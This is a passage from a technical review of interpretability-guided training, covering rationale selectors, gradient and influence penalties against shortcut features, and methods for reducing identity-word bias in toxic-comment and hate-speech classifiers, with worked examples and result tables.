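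Lei and colleagues trained the original model without human highlights and used them only for testing, on 994 reviews in which annotators had marked which aspect each sentence discusses. When the selector picked 14% of the words to predict the appearance rating, 96.3% of those words came from sentences about appearance. With 7% of the words, the figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. An attention model scored 80.6% for appearance, 88.4% for smell and 65.3% for palate. These figures show that the selector found the right topic, but not necessarily the right words, because any word in a sentence about smell, even "the", counts as correct for smell.

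The selector also had help from the choice of training data. People who like a beer's smell tend to like its appearance too, and the average correlation between ratings was 63.5%. Words about smell can therefore predict the appearance rating, and the cost function has no term that favors one kind of word over the other. Before training, Lei and colleagues chose 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the ratings were less correlated. This choice supplied human knowledge about which feature to use, which word selection alone would not have provided.

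### Supervising the selector

Researchers can also train the selector directly on human highlights, by adding a loss for each word where its choice differs from the annotator's. DeYoung and colleagues tried this on the ERASER benchmark, whose seven datasets include film reviews, fact-checking, reading comprehension, and articles on clinical trials. ERASER scores a model's task performance and its agreement with human highlights. One agreement measure, token F1, combines the share of selected words that people also marked with the share of marked words that the model selected. For models that score every word rather than selecting some words, ERASER also measures faithfulness through sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

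Measures of agreement with human highlights and measures of faithfulness to the classifier can favour different methods. On film reviews, attention weights agreed better with human highlights than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280). LIME is an attribution method that hides random words and fits a simple model to the changes in output. But removing the words LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence more than removing those with the highest attention weights (0.187 against 0.129), so LIME was more faithful by this measure.

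The table compares versions of the two-network model with and without highlights for the selector. Task scores are accuracy for commonsense questions and macro F1 for the rest.

| Dataset | Task score, labels only | Task score, with highlights | Token F1, labels only | Token F1, with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.920 | 0.914 | 0.322 | 0.285 |
| Fact-checking | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.000 | 0.234 |
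| Reading comprehension | 0.648 | 0.655 | 0.000 | 0.456 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.000 | 0.331 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.903 | 0.917 | 0.379 | 0.692 |

Highlights usually improved agreement with the human evidence, but on the two datasets with the longest documents, agreement was zero with or without them. They hardly changed task performance. On fact-checking, the model scored 0.718 when its selections had essentially no overlap with the human evidence and 0.719 when they had some. Good predictions therefore appear to be poor evidence that the selector has found the right passage.

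DeYoung and colleagues did not report sufficiency or comprehensiveness for these models because they considered hard selection faithful by construction. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) repeats the argument that a classifier restricted to the selected words must have based its decision on them. This argument holds for the predictor, but the selector that chooses those words has read the whole text.

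### When a full stop means a good beer

Suppose every beer review contains one comma and ends with a full stop, half of the reviews are positive, and the selector may pass on only one token. It could pass on an opinion word, such as "delicious" or "watery". It could also pass on the full stop when the review is positive and the comma when it is negative, and the predictor would learn that a full stop means a good beer. Either method lets the predictor label every review correctly. The training loss may even be slightly lower for the full stop, because selecting a token at the end of the text causes one switch, while selecting a word in the middle causes two.

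As with the two-feature model, the training objective does not favour the intended feature over the alternative. Here, though, the data need not contain a shortcut. Half of the reviews with a full stop are positive, so the full stop carries no information about the label. But once the selector follows the code, it creates a correlation, because all of the reviews from which it *selects* the full stop are positive.

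A correlation between the selected text and the label can start by accident. Suppose an untrained selector picks the full stop in 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones. When given a full stop, the predictor does best by predicting "positive" with 60% confidence. The selector can then reduce the loss by picking the full stop more often in positive reviews, which strengthens the correlation.

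Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) named this problem degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. They checked for it by training a separate classifier on the words the selector left out. If the selection contains the real evidence, this classifier should do badly. One of their selectors first predicted the label from the full review and then used that prediction to choose words. On sentences about a beer's appearance, its predictor was 87.0% accurate, but the classifier trained on the unselected words reached 85.8%, so the selector had left out nearly all the evidence.

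To fix this, they included the leftover classifier in training and penalised the selector when that classifier did well. This lowered the leftover classifier's accuracy to 73.6% and the main predictor's to 85.3%. Chance was about 50%, so the unselected words still contained a lot of evidence, though some of that is unavoidable when a selection can hold only about eight words.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied how the correlation arises in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, using the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues had cleaned. They first trained a selector with no incentive to help the predictor, so it picked an essentially random 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews for aroma. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little real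 sentiment. The 58% may slightly understate that sentiment, since this predictor had never seen fragments in training. But the predictor trained on fragments also did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorised accidental patterns. A selector rewarded for the predictor's accuracy could then reinforce such patterns.

To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add a third network, the attacker, which selects words from each review that make the predictor give the wrong label. This is easy if the predictor treats a full stop as positive, because negative reviews contain full stops too, and harder if it relies on "delicious", which few negative reviews contain. The predictor then also trains on the attacker's selections, with a target of 50% for each label.

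A negative review may still contain some real praise, and the attacker will find it. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews in which the selector picks a given phrase, and P₂ the share of negative reviews in which the attacker picks it. By the derivation in Liu and colleagues, the predictor's confidence that the phrase is positive settles at

$$1 - \frac{P_2}{2(P_1 + P_2)}$$

This is at least 0.75 as long as P₁ is no smaller than P₂, so the predictor can still learn from real praise. By the same formula, the confidence for a full stop in the example is also 0.75, because the selector can pick one in every positive review and the attacker can pick one in every negative review. The confidence is 1 for an opinion word that appears only in positive reviews. The attacker therefore doesn't rule out the code, but it breaks the tie between the code and the real evidence by making the code a worse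 solution.

Adding the attacker to the original design improved agreement with human highlights in all nine beer settings, by between 0.9 and 9.0 points of F1. The largest gain, from 48.8 to 57.8, was for appearance with 10% of the words selected. On hotel reviews about service, F1 rose from 33.5 to 47.1 while accuracy went from 97.5% to 97.0%, so accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement. The remedy also reduced the attacker's success from a much higher rate to around 50%, which is what random guessing would achieve. This drop is better evidence than the F1 scores that the predictor had stopped relying on arbitrary tokens, because it doesn't depend on what people highlighted. All of the text experiments used a single random seed, so some of the smaller gains may be noise.

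### Is the selected passage the reason?

Selecting a meaningless full stop looks suspicious, but *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows that a selector can also signal the label through plausible words. The selector can use any opaque classifier to predict the label from the full text, then pick the three most positive or most negative words to match. A second classifier can recover the label from those words. The result looks like a model that bases its prediction on opinion words, but the opaque classifier made the decision beforehand, for reasons those words may not reflect. Penalising the selector for leaving out informative text doesn't prevent this either, because it can include all the real evidence and add a small code that the predictor uses instead.

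Training on human highlights may make it harder to notice when such a model relies on a shortcut, because the words it selects look plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In their example, "Iran" strongly predicts a negative label in the training data, but annotators never highlight it, and the selector has learned to imitate them. The selector can infer a negative label from "Iran" and pass "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor never receives "Iran", yet changing that word to "Hawaii" would change the prediction.

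These are constructed cases, and the evidence that trained models behave this way is suggestive but not conclusive. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a model's prediction from only the positions of the selected words, not the words themselves. For Lei and colleagues' design, it guessed correctly 69% of the time on film reviews (chance is 50%) and 41% of the time on news articles with four topics (chance is 25%). The positions therefore carry information about the prediction, but the predictor may not use it. Some of that information could also have a harmless explanation, for example if people tend to put praise and criticism in different places.

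Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The words selected as evidence still changed in 23% of these cases for a REINFORCE-trained model and in 34% for a model of the kind Bastings and colleagues proposed. In the second model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. This instability doesn't prove that the selections are misleading, since a selector might reasonably switch between two equally good pieces of evidence, but it does make the selector hard to understand. Graduate students with machine-learning experience saw ten of a model's decisions, then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about as many as they would by guessing.

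Hard selection therefore guarantees only that the predictor did not receive the unselected words, which can still affect the prediction through the selector. It also tends to reduce accuracy. In Jacovi and Goldberg's comparison, the original design made 22% more errors on a large set of film reviews than a similar model that read the full text.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest reversing the order. The model predicts from the full text, and a selector then looks for a passage that leads the same predictor to the same answer. This loses no accuracy, and the user knows that the passage supports the prediction. But "disappointed" could pass that check even if the full-text prediction had depended on "Iran". To find out, someone would have to change "Iran" to "Hawaii" and run the whole model again.

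## Digits with a decoy patch: penalising the gradient on irrelevant pixels

Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" and running the model again tests only one word. The input gradient estimates the effect of a small change to each feature, and computing it for all features takes roughly as much computation as one prediction. On images of handwritten digits, Ross and colleagues needed about 0.000045 seconds per image for a gradient and 1.54 seconds for LIME, which runs the model many times. Gradients are therefore fast enough to compute throughout training, and the 2017 method penalises large gradients on features that a person has marked as irrelevant. It works with any differentiable network and needs no selector.

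### A loss with three terms

Let p_n(k) be the probability that the network gives to class k for example n, and let y_n be the correct class. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n} \log p_n(y_n) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, and the third is weight decay. In the second term, λ₁ is the penalty strength, and the mask A_nd is 1 if feature d should be irrelevant in example n. With K classes, the gradient that the mask selects is

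$$g_{nd} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \big(\log p_n(1) + \dots + \log p_n(K)\big)$$

The penalty uses the logarithms of the class probabilities because this worked best in practice. The two-feature model suggests why. With weights (2, 2) and input (1, 1), the score is 4 and the probability of the positive class is 0.98. Because the model is already nearly certain, the gradient of that probability with respect to the shortcut is only 0.035, even though the shortcut contributes half the score. The gradient of the summed logarithms is −1.93, because the logarithm of the unlikely class's probability still changes quickly. This can't be the whole reason, since the logarithm of the predicted class's probability also changes little when the model is confident, and penalising its gradient alone gave comparable results.

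The loss shrinks gradients in irrelevant regions but does not enlarge them in relevant ones. If an image shows a clear 7, changing one pixel of the 7 should hardly affect the prediction, so a good model may well have small gradients there. The target gradient for an irrelevant pixel is always zero, but nobody knows in advance how large the gradient for a relevant pixel should be.

Because the penalty is soft, the model can still use a wrongly masked feature that carries evidence no other feature supplies, although doing so adds to the loss. Masks can also be missing for some examples, since an all-zero mask adds nothing to the second term. If the mask is all ones, the loss discourages sensitivity to every feature. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) links this case to "double backpropagation", which Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun introduced in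 1992 to improve generalisation.

The older name describes the extra work in training. Training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights, but this loss already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so the software has to differentiate a gradient. For a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = v·max(0, wx), the input gradient of f is vw when the unit is active, so the penalty is λ₁(vw)². The derivative of the penalty with respect to w is 2λ₁v²w, and training moves w in the opposite direction, towards zero. In a larger network, the program works backwards through the layers to get the input gradient, then backwards through that calculation to find how each weight affects it.

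### Digits, flowers and coloured squares

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on data in which they had planted shortcuts. Decoy MNIST takes a standard collection of handwritten digits and adds a 4×4 grey patch in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the patch has brightness 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 0 gets a white patch and a 9 a nearly black one. In the test images, the brightness is random.

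A small network with two hidden layers reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary digits. With the patches added, it reached 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. Chance is 10%, so the network was still using the digits to some extent. Penalising the gradients on the patches brought test accuracy back to the level for ordinary digits. This is about the easiest case for the method, because the mask covers the patches exactly and the corners could simply have been blanked out instead.

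*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), a comparison of six correction methods, repeated the test with its own setup. The penalty raised accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same as on digits without patches. A few dozen masks were enough, and the penalty also worked when the researchers added it after 50 rounds of ordinary training. Their score for how strongly attributions fall on the patch dropped from 23.1 to 0 with input gradients, which the penalty acts on directly, but only from 59.8 to 32.1 with LIME. Checking the correction only with the attribution method it penalises will therefore tend to make it look more complete than other methods suggest.

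The second dataset, Iris-Cancer, joins the four measurements of a flower to the thirty measurements of a breast tumour. Each type of tumour is paired with the same species of flower, so either set of measurements predicts the label. Over 350 random splits of the 100 examples, average test accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test data. After training with a penalty on those measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without them. LIME would have been misleading here, because it identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement, even though the fall in accuracy shows that the model relied on the flower measurements.

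In the third task, two rules separate the classes equally well. Each image is a 5×5 grid of coloured squares. In the first class, the four corners have the same colour and the three middle squares of the top row all have different colours. In the second class, neither is true. Networks consistently learned the corner rule. Penalising the gradient on the corners made them learn the top-row rule instead, although intermediate settings produced a mixture of the two. The switch took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the data, when these appeared in training batches at random, and 50 when every batch included some.

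The choice of rule also affected how much data the network needed. Penalising gradients everywhere except the corners gave 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, whereas ordinary training needed almost 10,000. Penalising gradients on the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough, probably because the top-row rule is harder to learn. Its three different colours can occur in 24 ways, compared with only four for identical corners.

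### Choosing the penalty strength when every dataset has the shortcut

People usually choose the λ₁ that gives the highest accuracy on held-out validation data. If the validation images have the same informative patches, this favours a λ₁ that is too small, because a model that uses the patches gets more of those images right.

Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are roughly equal. Suppose the classification loss starts at 2.3 per image, the value for uniform guessing among ten digits, and the squared gradients on the patch add up to 0.0023. Then λ₁ should be about 1,000, the value they used in most experiments. When they tested this, accuracy on the test set was highest in this range, and a λ₁ ten times too large or too small made little difference. At much higher values, the classification loss has little influence and the model does no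 better than guessing. In a simple two-dimensional problem, Ross also found that a very strong penalty flattened the models' gradients near the edges of the training data, which satisfies the penalty without giving a sensible decision rule.

The main attraction of the balancing rule is that it doesn't require data without the shortcut. But equal loss terms don't show that the model has stopped using the shortcut. Ross and colleagues could confirm this only because they had built test sets in which the shortcut failed.

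### Finding another explanation without annotations

When nobody knows which features are misleading, Ross and colleagues propose training a series of models, each with a penalty on the features that earlier models used most. The first model trains without this penalty. The program then computes the model's input gradients and, in each example, marks every feature whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one. These features, typically 2% to 5% of the total, form a mask that tells the program which gradients to penalise in the second model. The program adds the second model's main features to the mask before training the third, and so on. The series ends when accuracy drops or the gradients stop changing, and an expert chooses among the models.

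On the coloured squares, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had no rule left to use and did little better than guessing. On Iris-Cancer, the first model relied heavily on the flower data, and later models had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored the accuracy for ordinary digits, but by the last repetition some models were using the patches again. The method helped less on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. The most important words changed from model to model and mostly remained sensible, but test accuracy was unstable.

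The planted shortcuts suited the method because the first model relied on them heavily. If the first model had relied on the intended feature, the second would have moved away from it, so the expert's choice at the end is essential. The method can also fail before there is anything to choose between. If a model has weights (2, 2), its two gradients are equally large, so the mask covers both features and the next model has nothing left to use. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, acknowledge this problem and train the models together instead, with a penalty on the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients:

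$$\cos^2(g_a, g_b) = \frac{(g_a \cdot g_b)^2}{\lVert g_a\rVert^2\,\lVert g_b\rVert^2}$$

Two copies of the model with weights (2, 2) have a penalty of 1, while the pair (4, 0) and (0, 4) has a penalty of 0. This method closely recovered all four valid rules in an artificial problem with eight features. The method is harder to use on images because two models can have unrelated gradients by using alternate pixels of the same object. The researchers therefore suggest first compressing each image into a few meaningful dimensions.

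### A biologist and the sugar beet leaves

An expert can also find the shortcut by looking at a trained model's attributions, then mark it for the next round of training. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) turned this into a loop in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. The model predicts a label and shows which parts of the input it relied on. A person corrects the label if it is wrong, or marks the parts that should not have mattered if the label is right for the wrong reason. The model then trains on the correction.

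The correction can be added to training as a gradient penalty like that of Ross and colleagues, or as counterexamples. These are copies of the image that keep its label but have the pixels marked as irrelevant randomised. On clothing images with decoy patches, test accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one counterexample per image. It was 85% with either three counterexamples per image or the gradient penalty. Counterexamples also work with models that aren't differentiable, but someone has to decide how to randomise the marked pixels.

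The main experiment used 2,410 images of leaf discs from sugar beet plants, either healthy or infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient jelly, and the camera recorded many wavelengths beyond visible light. A network distinguished healthy from infected discs with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class). Its attributions showed that it classified infected samples by the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently.

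A plant biologist judged the background always irrelevant, so the mask covered everything except the leaf. Schramowski and colleagues penalised gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, where each value summarises a patch of the image, instead of at single pixels. The corrected network focused on the leaf, often on the spots themselves, and its accuracy fell to 95%. The team had no test images free of the agar shortcut, so they replaced the background with a uniform value. When this value was the background average, the original network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. When it was the average of the whole image, the scores were 50% and 82%. The correction helped in both cases, but the size of the benefit depended on the replacement value.

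A second network, which received only ordinary colour images, was harder to correct. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and it still used the background in some runs, even though the researchers tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000. The infrared data probably gave the first network enough evidence in the leaf to replace the agar, while the colour images did not. The researchers chose λ₁ by looking at the attributions, so they favoured attributions that looked plausible. The test with replaced backgrounds, which they ran only on the first network, is therefore better evidence than the attributions.

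The interaction was also simpler than the proposed loop, because the biologist made one general judgement and the researchers applied it to every image. The researchers also surveyed 106 people about their trust in a simulated classifier whose accuracy rose to 100%. Participants who saw explanations based on a wrong rule trusted it less than those who saw correct explanations or no explanations, although the predictions were identical. Participants did not correct any explanations, so the survey did not test whether correcting them builds trust.

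Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that annotation takes time, that nobody knows how many interactions a model will need, and that correction can lower accuracy. The approach also assumes that the attributions are faithful and that the expert is right, but the researchers note that even scientists don't always know the correct reasons.

### Penalising influence instead of gradients

An input gradient describes a model whose weights are fixed. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, wanted the penalty to reflect how the training data shape those weights. They started from influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how a trained model would change if someone altered one training example. For a change in the input x of example z, the effect on the weights is approximately

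$$H^{-1}\,\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

up to sign. The last part measures how changing each feature would alter the loss gradient that updates the weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Shao and colleagues replace H with the identity matrix, which avoids calculating and inverting it. They then add up the remaining values for each feature, multiply the sum by the feature's input gradient, and penalise the square of the product where the mask is 1. Without H, the quantity describes the immediate push on the weights more than the final trained model, so it is only loosely an influence function.

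On Decoy MNIST, the new penalty corrected the network in fewer passes through the data than the gradient penalty, but the full run took nine minutes instead of seven. Shao and colleagues also fine-tuned a large image network on photographs of horses and dogs, where a source tag in the corner of many horse photographs revealed the class, and on colour images of the sugar beet leaves. They tested each network twice, once with the irrelevant region randomised and once with the rest of the image randomised. A network that uses the intended features should score high on the first test and low on the second.

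| Test | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Influence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs, irrelevant region randomised | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Horses and dogs, rest of image randomised | 74% | 65% | 76% |
| Leaves, background randomised | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Leaves, leaf randomised | 70% | 54% | 51% |

The leaf results favour the influence penalty, although 62% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The photograph results are less convincing, because the network trained with the influence penalty still scored 76% with the animal randomised. This was slightly more than the uncorrected network scored, so it could apparently still use the tag. The gradient penalty did better on this test.

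The influence penalty is also more sensitive to bad masks. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, it did slightly better than the gradient penalty on Decoy MNIST with correct masks, reaching 99.1% accuracy. With arbitrary masks, its accuracy fell 22 points below that of an uncorrected network, while the gradient penalty did no harm. The researchers also found it slow and difficult to tune. Shao and colleagues set its strength by comparing the sizes of the loss terms, which gave 10⁷ for the photographs and 10⁻⁴ for the leaves. They acknowledge that they simulated the human feedback and that their masks cannot express statements such as "colour is irrelevant".

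### The limits of a pixel mask

Ross and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. A person can mark a patch in the corner, but single pixels, like the numbers that represent a word inside a network, often mean little on their own. They also acknowledge saturation as a weakness of input gradients.

Gradients can also change sharply over short distances, so even if a feature's gradient is small at a training image, the network may still use that feature in slightly different images. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient they can find when the masked features vary within a small range. Finding the true maximum is impractical for a deep network, so they approximate it, for example by sampling random changes. They report about 20% fewer test errors than with the best earlier methods.

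Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested gradient penalties on a wider range of shortcuts. They placed items of clothing on photographic backgrounds, and the shortcut was a coloured patch, a background that matched the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. The penalties raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The accuracy gain was this small even though the researchers chose λ by its accuracy on shortcut-free test data, which most practitioners would not have. Training the network on additional copies of the images with the background removed improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This worked best for patches and strongly predictive backgrounds. It helped less with the colour cast, which no mask can separate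 from the clothing it covers.

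## Toxic comments: teaching a classifier to ignore identity words

Masks are easier to make for text when the shortcut is a word, because one word list works for every example. Researchers have tried this mostly on abusive-comment classifiers, which tend to learn that words such as "gay" and "Muslim" signal abuse. Slides published by Data Council, a conference organiser, show toxicity scores of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" and 0.46 for "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam".

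*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) traces this bias to imbalances in the training data. People who attack a group usually name it, so its name appears more often in toxic comments than in others. Some harmless comments also name the group, so more data can help here, unlike in the two-feature example. The slides describe adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which the team assumed to be non-toxic, to 127,820 comments. But this method requires knowing which words need balancing, and anyone who knows them can include them directly in the loss.

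### A target for each listed word

Liu and Avci trained a small convolutional network on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, 9.7% of them toxic. Their loss for one comment is

$$-\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2$$

where aᵢ is the integrated-gradients attribution of word i towards the toxic class and tᵢ is its target. The target is 0 for a word on the list of identity terms. For any other word, the target is whatever its attribution already is, so the difference is zero and the network can use the word freely.

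The ordinary network gave "I am gay" a toxicity of 0.915. Suppose an empty comment scores 0.05, and the attributions are 0.01 for "I", 0.005 for "am" and 0.85 for "gay", which add up to the 0.865 difference between the two scores. Only "gay" is on the list, so the penalty before weighting is 0.85², or 0.72. The task loss for this non-toxic comment is −log(1 − 0.915), or 2.47. Liu and Avci set λ to 10⁶, so the weighted penalty is about 720,000 and outweighs the task loss until the attribution of "gay" falls to about 0.0016. After training with the penalty, "I am gay" scored 0.141 and "I am straight" scored 0.144.

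To measure fairness, they filled templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "I hate ___" with different identity terms. If FPR is the share of non-toxic sentences that the classifier calls toxic, and FPRₜ is the same share for sentences with term t, the false-positive gap is

$$\sum_t \lvert \text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t \rvert$$

The false-negative gap does the same for toxic sentences that the classifier misses. The table also gives the AUC, the probability that a random toxic sentence scores higher than a random non-toxic one.

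| Training | F1, Wikipedia comments | AUC, templates | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Ten times the weight on comments with identity terms | 0.739 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| All identity terms replaced by one token | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribution prior | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary, then fine-tuned with the prior | 0.720 | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

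Replacing the identity terms closes both gaps automatically, because sentences that differ only in those terms become identical. However, it also lowered F1 on real comments by 12 points, whereas the prior did not lower it. The prior's main drawback was training time, which rose from one minute to 30, or to 6 with ten integration steps instead of fifty.

The evidence for fairness comes mostly from the templates. On real comments that contain identity terms, the prior raised F1 only from 0.692 to 0.697. The list seems to have covered the terms in the templates, since replacement would otherwise have been very unlikely to produce gaps of exactly zero. The test therefore doesn't show how the classifier treats groups that the list omits. Because every template sentence names a group, the templates also don't test whether the classifier can tell "I hate Muslims" from "I hate Mondays".

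Liu and Avci also used the prior to raise attributions, with a target of 1 for each word on a list of toxic words. The attributions in a comment add up to a difference between two probabilities, which is at most 1, so two toxic words can't both meet the target unless other words have negative attributions. The penalty still pushes the toxic words' attributions up. With 5% of the training data, the average attribution of "moron" rose from 0.002 to 0.462. With 1% or 5% of the data, the network trained with the prior was much more accurate than one trained the ordinary way, but its advantage shrank as the ordinary network had more comments from which to learn the toxic words. With the least training data, however, both networks were less accurate than a simple rule that calls a comment toxic if it contains any word on the list.

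### Penalising a word's average effect

A classifier of hate speech shouldn't ignore identity words entirely, because hate speech is usually about a group. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, therefore looked for a penalty that would let these words count in combination with others. They used an occlusion method that masks a word w and averages the effect over many possible contexts:

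$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{contexts}}\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\big]$$

Here s is the score for hate minus the score for no hate, and a language model supplies alternatives for the words around w. The penalty is λ times the sum of φ(w)² over the listed words.

Suppose a classifier adds 2 to the hate score when "disgusting" stands next to "Muslims", and nothing for either word alone. In a post with both words, masking "Muslims" lowers the score by 2, so a penalty on plain occlusion would be 4λ. If "disgusting" appears next to "Muslims" in only 5% of the language model's alternatives, the average effect is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.01λ. The classifier can therefore keep the combination with almost no penalty. If it added 2 for "Muslims" in every context, the penalty would be 4λ by either measure.

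Kennedy and colleagues chose 25 identity words from the features that a linear classifier weighted most heavily. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. To count false alarms, they used 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing those words and assumed that none were hateful. The results are averages over ten runs.

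| Training | F1, Gab posts | Accuracy, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Listed words deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Penalty on plain occlusion, λ = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| Penalty on average effect, λ = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Penalty on average effect, λ = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

The last row is the best evidence for the method. That classifier raised about as few false alarms as deletion did but found more of the hateful posts (69% recall against 60%). The F1 gain at the lower strength, from 67.9 to 69.5, is small compared with the variation between runs. When the classifier was trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the stronger penalty raised accuracy on news articles from 92.3% to 95.4% and left F1 about the same. Training took about four times as long as usual.

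Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiments and confirmed part of this. Their scores for the Gab classifiers were mostly lower than the original ones, but the weaker penalty still raised F1 from 60.1 to 64.2 and accuracy on news articles from 70.5% to 74.6%. Deleting the identity words raised accuracy on the articles much more, to 84.4%. For Stormfront, however, the penalty slightly lowered accuracy on news articles.

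### Doing without the list

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tested Kennedy and colleagues' method with lists that were wrong for the task. On English tweets about women, removing "woman" and "women" from the list lowered F1 for misogyny from 60.5 to 43.7. It also lowered the AUC on template sentences, averaged over identity terms, from 78.1% to 68.6%, below ordinary BERT's 71.0%. Translating the list into Italian with Google Translate didn't help either.

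Their alternative is a penalty on narrow attention, whichever word receives it. If aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that token i gives to token j in one layer of BERT, the entropy

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$$

is highest when the weights are all equal. The method averages the entropy over tokens, sums it over layers, and subtracts a multiple of the result from the task loss, so the loss falls as attention spreads out. Attanasio and colleagues average the weights over BERT's attention heads and normalise them again with a softmax before computing the entropy. This makes the range narrow. For four tokens, it runs from 1.27 when all attention falls on one token to 1.39 when attention is even.

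On the English misogyny data, the AUC on templates rose from 71.0% to 80.1%, and F1 on real tweets stayed at about 70. This is better than the listed-word penalty, which lowered F1 by ten points. In Italian, the AUC rose only from 47.3% to 48.6%, still below the 50% expected by chance. On a third dataset, with many kinds of target, the AUC rose from 69.4% to 74.3% and F1 for hateful tweets rose from 70.1 to 91.9. However, labelling every test tweet hateful would give an F1 of about 94, because 88% of them are hateful.

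Low entropy also shows which words an ordinary BERT model has learned in a narrow context. These included slurs, but also "girls", "trying" and "okay", the last two of which are very unlikely to appear on a list of identity terms.

### When the identity word is the evidence

When "gay" is used as an insult, as in "that is so gay", there may be no other offensive word in the sentence, but a target of zero for "gay" trains the classifier to rely on the other words. Liu and Avci acknowledge this problem. Their list also includes "queer", which some people use as a slur and others use to describe themselves. Averaging over contexts helps only if the surrounding words show which use is meant. Some prejudiced posts contain no listed word, such as one cited by Kennedy and colleagues that defends an insult to Haiti and Africa as "simply speaking the truth".

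Highlighting individual posts lets annotators mark a word in one place and not in another. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, and three crowd workers labelled each one as hateful, offensive or normal. For the hateful and offensive posts, two or three workers highlighted the words that justified the label, about 5.5 per post. Their highlights contradict the word lists, since "white" is one of the 25 words that Kennedy and colleagues penalised but also one of the three content words that workers highlighted most often in offensive posts.

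Mathew and colleagues turned the highlights into targets for the network's attention. If mᵢ is the share of annotators who highlighted word i, its target is

$$\frac{e^{m_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{m_j/\tau}}$$

where a smaller temperature τ concentrates the target on the highlighted words. For a four-word post with shares of 0, 1, 2/3 and 0, the targets are 0.15, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.15 at τ = 1, and 0.01, 0.83, 0.16 and 0.01 at τ = 0.2. Normal posts have no highlights, so their target is equal attention to every word, which is also what the entropy penalty rewards. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) still uses these averaged targets.

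*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) penalised the squared difference between attention and a mask of the words that at least half of the annotators had highlighted. The penalty applied only to hateful and offensive posts. The table compares the two methods with ordinary BERT. Group AUC measures how well a classifier separates toxic from normal posts that mention a given group, with most weight on the groups where it does worst.

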